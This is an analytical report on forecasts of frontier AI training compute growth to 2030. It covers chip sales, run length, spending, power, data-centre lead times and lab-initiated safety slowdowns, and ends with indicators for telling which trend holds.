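Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar conclusion. The researchers expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year, with the largest run reaching about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. They wrote that on current trends the largest runs would need about 10 GW by then, more than all but the largest power plants generate.

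Their headline claim was that the largest models of 2030 would take 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. But if Grok 4 is the starting point, their estimate of 1e29 FLOP for 2030 is only a 200-fold increase. Growing 200-fold between July 2025 and mid-2030 means growing 2.9-fold a year, so the 1e29 forecast could come true even if growth slowed well below the fourfold annual rate that the researchers expected to continue.

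The 2024 figure of 2e29 FLOP is also easier to reach than it looks, since getting there by mid-2030 would take 3.3-fold annual growth from Grok 4. But if no run had passed Grok 4 by December 2026, developers would need 5.5-fold annual growth over the remaining three and a half years.

The 2025 report's outlook was worse for the supply of human writing but better for the total supply of data. The researchers thought that training runs could plausibly use up public text before 2027, but that images, video and text written by AI models would fill the gap. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 37 trillion a year.

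Nesov doubts that reasoning training will easily replace human text. He points out in *Slowdown After 2028* that current methods may mostly draw out abilities a model has already learned from human text. If so, developers could use a great deal of compute on reasoning training and gain little.

### How long can a run last?

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that, on current trends, frontier runs would reach a full year around 2029, with a 90 per cent interval from 2026 to 2036. Its researchers think developers are unlikely to go beyond a year.

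The economic limit may come sooner. A developer who wants to finish a model by a given date can start early and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor *g* each year, the useful work that a run of *T* years can do by the deadline is proportional to

*T* / *g*^*T*

The best length for a training run, in years, is *T* = 1 / ln *g*, where *g* is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length is about 8.6 months. If the trend in run length continues, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

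Faster algorithmic progress makes long training runs less attractive. The best length for a run would be a year if algorithms improved twofold a year, but under six months if they improved sixfold a year, the upper end of the estimate.

The LessWrong post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tested the theory behind this limit against past runs. It found that two of the theory's assumptions were false, although past run lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the theory's limits. The post still estimated a limit of about a year, at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

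It is unclear whether training runs are still getting longer. Runs on course to reach 8.6 months in May 2027 would have lasted about five months in September 2025, but Epoch AI wrote that month that recent reports suggested frontier runs had settled at around two months. If so, they stopped lengthening well short of the limit, and compute growth now depends entirely on using more and better chips.

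None of the cost forecasts from 2018 to 2022 accounted for the length of training runs. Today's analysts do, which adds a real constraint, but it would slow growth less than the budget caps in the earlier forecasts were supposed to. If compute is growing fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth without that contribution would be about 3.6-fold a year.

### Do chip sales support fivefold growth?

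Growth in the largest run comes from growth in the world's total computing power, longer runs, and a rising share of the world's chips for that run:

run growth = growth in computing power × growth in run length × growth in the run's share

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year and use a constant share of the chips, the computing power used in the largest run would grow 3.5-fold a year. For it to grow fivefold a year, the run's share of the chips would have to rise by 43 per cent a year, or double every year if runs stopped getting longer.

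The share of the world's installed capacity used by one frontier run could rise for some time because it started out small. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one such run used about 2.5 per cent while it was under way. This fits what is known about Grok 4, since xAI's Colossus 1 held about 3 per cent of the world's capacity in February 2025.

A generous upper limit for one run is 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google owns about a quarter of the total, more than any other company, and the limit assumes that it would put 80 per cent of its computing power into one run. The table shows when the largest run would reach this limit if it used 2.5 per cent of the world's total in September 2025.

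| Growth in the largest run | If runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year | If runs stop getting longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
| 4.2-fold a year | 2037 | September 2029 |
| 3.5-fold a year | never | late 2031 |

If training runs got longer until May 2027 and then stayed the same length, fivefold growth could last until about mid-2029. The limit would probably come earlier, because Google also needs its chips for cloud customers, search and advertising. If no company would use more than 10 per cent of the world's chips for one run, the September 2028 date would move to September 2027.

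These dates depend on how large the largest run is now. If nobody had done a larger run than Grok 4 by December 2026, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have fallen below 1 per cent, because the stock of chips had more than tripled since Grok 4. Fivefold growth from there, without longer runs, could last until 2031 instead of September 2028. Correcting Lohn and Musser's outdated starting point also moved their dates later, by two years.

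### Frontier labs' share of the chips

A lab can give a larger share of its chips to one training run, and can also get more of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could still take over plenty of computing power from others.

A researcher at Epoch AI illustrated how quickly AI companies could run out of room to grow faster than the world's total computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a fifth of that total and quadrupled their computing power every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five.

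The total has since grown more slowly. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a recent year. At that rate, the two labs would reach 80 per cent around early 2029, just over three years from the end of 2025, instead of in late 2030.

But the labs' growth may also slow. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their computing power is growing even faster because each dollar buys more computation every year, but a period of very rapid revenue growth paid for much of the increase.

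The largest improvement on the old arguments is that Epoch AI distinguishes between the world's chips, the chips the labs use and the chips one run occupies. Lohn and Musser asked when a single run would need every accelerator in the world. Epoch AI's researchers can say how far a run could grow before it needed all the labs' chips, and how far the labs' use could grow before it needed all the world's chips.

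### Can spending keep up?

With price-performance improving 49 per cent a year, even 2.5-fold annual growth in chip sales requires spending to grow about 1.7-fold a year from its 2026 level of close to $1 trillion.

If the leading labs already had most of the world's chips, keeping their own growth at fourfold would be much harder, because spending across the whole industry would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI gives $1 trillion in 2027 as a possible starting point for that case.

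| Year | Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Labs grow fourfold a year with no chips left to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 trillion (3 per cent of US GDP) | |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion (5 per cent) | $1 trillion (3 per cent) |
| 2028 | $2.8 trillion (9 per cent) | $2.7 trillion (9 per cent) |
| 2029 | $4.7 trillion (15 per cent) | $7.2 trillion (23 per cent) |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion (26 per cent) | $19 trillion (62 per cent) |

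The percentages compare worldwide spending with current US GDP, so they overstate the burden on the United States. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counted only investment within the country and found that AI infrastructure accounted for about 0.8 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure accounted for about 1.5 per cent, up from an average of 0.7 per cent from 2015 to 2022.

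Still, neither column's trend can continue to 2030 if the economy grows at its normal rate. Faster economic growth would help only slowly. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, the speakers defend a projection that the economy could be growing 10 per cent a year by 2035. Even that is much slower than the growth of spending in the first column, which is nearly 70 per cent a year.

Electricity would be a problem too. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 GW to power about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 16 million then operating worldwide needed about 18 GW. If computing power grew 2.5-fold and chips became 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, demand would nearly double annually and reach 260 GW by the end of 2029, more than half of the average 477 GW that the United States generated in 2023.

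Carey also concluded that spending could not keep up, but he judged how much was too much by comparison with the Manhattan Project. Today's argument does not depend on such a comparison, because almost anyone would agree that spending a quarter of GDP would be out of reach. But it does not establish at what lower level investors would stop, which the old forecasters judged badly.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov expects the largest training systems to draw 2 GW in 2028, less than half what the 2022 to 2026 trend would imply, and 5 GW between 2029 and 2031. A 5 GW system would cost at least $50 billion a year, and a company that spent the same amount on serving customers would need $100 billion a year. After that, he expects training compute to grow not much faster than price-performance.

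*Slowdown After 2028* argues that it would then take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth. The arithmetic is plausible. A 10,000-fold increase takes under six years at fivefold annual growth, but 23 years if training runs grow only as fast as the computing power a dollar buys, at 49 per cent a year. The paper makes an exception if AI becomes a transformative commercial success before 2029.

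Of the current estimates, Nesov's budget of $100 billion a year is most like Carey's cap. It is a judgement about what companies will pay, and if it were ten times too low, growth would last a year or two longer. It is also only twice what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026, and the old forecasts that fell furthest short were similarly close to the budgets of their time.

### Longer lead times

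Larger projects also take longer to turn money into models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that this could slow growth before investors reach any spending limit. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they prefer to pay for a moderate increase in compute, sell the resulting product and then decide whether to pay for more. Larger increases take longer to build, so each round takes longer than the last.

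If developers finished each tenfold increase before starting the next, growth would depend on the length of the cycle:

growth per year = 10^(1 / years per tenfold increase)

Fivefold growth requires a cycle of 1.4 years. A cycle of 2.1 years, Epoch AI's figure for building a gigawatt-scale data centre, would allow threefold growth, and a three-year cycle about 2.2-fold. But developers currently overlap their projects, which can keep growth fast even when each one takes years. Meta, for example, planned its Hyperion site in Louisiana while others were still building the sites that came before it.

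Investors have to fund each project before they know how the previous one did. They have done this since 2023, while AI revenue was growing several-fold a year. If revenue disappointed them, they would probably go back to waiting for each project's results before funding the next, and long lead times would then begin to slow growth.

Plans for the largest sites show some sign of slower growth. From Colossus 2 in November 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028, the capacity of the largest site should grow about 2.2-fold a year, compared with 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. A company could still announce a larger site, but since sites take two years to build, it would have to be under construction already to open in early 2028.

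Lead times played almost no part in the old forecasts. Epoch AI's argument about lead times is the only current one that explains why growth might slow while money, chips and power are all still available, as happened after AlphaGo Zero.

### Which of the old errors return?

| Old error | In today's arguments |
|---|---|
| A mismeasured trend | Partly returns. Analysts measure growth across many models, but have few reliable estimates since mid-2025 |
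| A spending cap chosen by analogy | Mostly repaired. Analysts compare spending with revenue, profits and the whole economy, but still have to guess when investors will stop |
| Frozen price-performance | Repaired. The calculations include cheaper and more energy-efficient chips |
| Fixed supply | Mostly repaired. Chip production grows in the calculations, but the 2024 power estimate relied on cautious forecasts |
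| Confusing one run with the whole fleet | Repaired in Epoch AI's work, but easy for readers to repeat |

The first error is the most serious. Epoch AI's fivefold figure seems to rest mainly on models released by 2025, and its researcher acknowledged in May 2026 that there was little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. Kaplan's disclosure has since added to the doubt. Forecasts of when fivefold growth will end may therefore concern a trend that has already ended, as Lohn and Musser's did in 2022.

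Forecasts of continued growth have the same problem if they rely on an outdated trend. If the largest training run has hardly grown since Grok 4, growth would have to speed up to reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030, even though power and chip limits might allow a run that large.

Confusing a single training run with the world's total stock of chips is less of a problem in the studies than in how people use them. For example, chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year don't limit a single run to the same growth rate until that run needs a large share of the world's chips.

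### Why growth may not hit a wall

The case for continued growth is strongest up to 2028, because much of the computing power available by then will come from sites that companies are already building. In 2025, Epoch AI judged that companies' spending plans were consistent with compute growing on trend until at least 2028. On its November 2026 dashboard, it still describes the trends in compute, cost and data-centre size as "set to continue through 2030".

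If all 3.7 million H100-equivalents at Hyperion ran at 40 per cent of peak speed for three months, they would perform 1.2e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.3e28 in 8-bit, which is 23 to 47 times Grok 4's compute. A run that began when Hyperion opened in January 2028 and finished in April would need about 4e28 FLOP to be on the fivefold trend, so the site would fall short on its own. A developer could reach 4e28 FLOP with two sites or with a six-month run in 8-bit arithmetic.

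Growth after that depends on spending that companies have yet to commit, but compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level until 2030 and performance per dollar rose by 49 per cent a year, the stock of AI chips sold would still grow 1.7-fold a year. It would rise from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 450 million at the end of 2030, ignoring chips that wear out. Epoch AI doesn't expect a "wall" in 2029 for much the same reason, and adds that labs can keep improving models with a fixed amount of compute.

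If runs kept using the same share of that stock for the same length of time, their compute would also grow 1.7-fold a year, which is faster than Moore's law but far slower than the recent trend. So unless spending shrinks, the slowdown arguments support at most a fall in growth from fivefold a year to between 1.7-fold and 3.5-fold.

Growth could also exceed the trend. Epoch AI noted that, in a simple economic model, the best level of investment would quickly rise to a double-digit percentage of world output if investors came to believe a large enough training run could automate all work. That would remove the spending limit but not the need to build power plants and chip factories.

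### Slowing on purpose

None of the cost forecasters considered that a lab with enough money and chips might delay training for safety reasons. In 2019, some environmental researchers wanted developers to use less compute but did not predict that they would. By late 2026, the heads of two leading labs were calling for slower progress.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that pretraining of Anthropic's next model would move from November to January, a six-week delay meant mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over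 safety concerns* (2026).

Altman said that a security breach at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

A six-week delay has little effect on a fivefold annual trend. A run that starts six weeks late is about 17 per cent smaller than the trend implies for its start date, which is well within the error of outside estimates. Lowering average growth from fivefold to 3.5-fold a year over four years would take delays totalling nearly 11 months, or seven to eight delays of this length.

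Outsiders also have trouble telling a real pause from normal scheduling. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time for post-training. Another thought that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company would expose it. Even a real pause in pretraining leaves the chips free for reinforcement learning, so total training compute could keep growing.

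The larger proposals could matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws that include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He suggested measuring progress partly by pretraining loss. Kaplan pointed out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss alone, a lab could stop enlarging its pretraining runs and put the compute into reinforcement learning.

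In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how labs use their chips instead. In their example, a lab cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and uses most of the rest to serve customers. This would reduce the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 3.3. But if the lab's total compute kept quadrupling every year, capabilities research would have as much compute as before in about ten months. To have a lasting effect, the limit would have to tighten as the lab's compute grew.

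Deliberate restraint makes a slowdown harder to forecast because it does not depend on resources. A formula based on money, power or chips gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but a lab or government could choose to slow down sooner. Competition discourages this. Amodei noted that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that slows down alone may lose its lead.

### What would settle the question before 2030

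The clearest test is the size of the largest known run. The table extends Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP from July 2025 at different rates.

| Growth per year | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (recent trend for language models) | 1.3e28 | 6.3e28 | 3.1e29 |
| 4.2-fold (GPT-3 to Grok 4) | 8.8e27 | 3.7e28 | 1.6e29 |
| 3.5-fold (chip sales and longer runs) | 6.1e27 | 2.1e28 | 7.5e28 |
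| 2.5-fold (chip sales alone) | 3.1e27 | 7.8e27 | 2.0e28 |
| 1.5-fold (cheaper chips alone) | 1.1e27 | 1.7e27 | 2.5e27 |

Outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two, so they could not distinguish between the top two rows before 2029, though they could distinguish fivefold from 2.5-fold growth by July 2027. A run above 1e28 FLOP by then would be strong evidence that the trend had continued despite the gap after Grok 4. If the largest known run were still below 3e27, the trend would almost certainly have ended, unless companies were hiding much larger runs.

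Other signs would appear earlier or help to explain the result:

- Chip sales: continued 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold per quarter through 2028 would favour continued scaling. A fall towards 1.5-fold would mean that spending had stopped rising.
- Data centres: Hyperion opening on schedule, and companies starting work in 2027 on sites several times larger, would count against the lead-time argument. Delays at Hyperion and its successors would support it.
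- Run length: runs of six months or more in 2027 would show that developers were still lengthening them. Runs of two or three months would mean that this source of growth had gone.
- The labs' share: if OpenAI and Anthropic together used more than half of the world's AI chips by 2028, their growth would soon have to slow to that of the industry.
- Anthropic's next model: pretraining in January 2027 would make the delay a minor event. Repeated extensions, or similar delays at other labs, would make restraint a real cause of slower growth.

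If the largest training runs stopped growing, the price of renting chips could help show why. Prices should rise, as they did in early 2026, if chips or power were scarce, and fall if investors had withdrawn. If labs had chosen to slow down, the effect on prices would depend on whether they kept using the chips to serve customers, so the labs' statements and independent audits would be better evidence.
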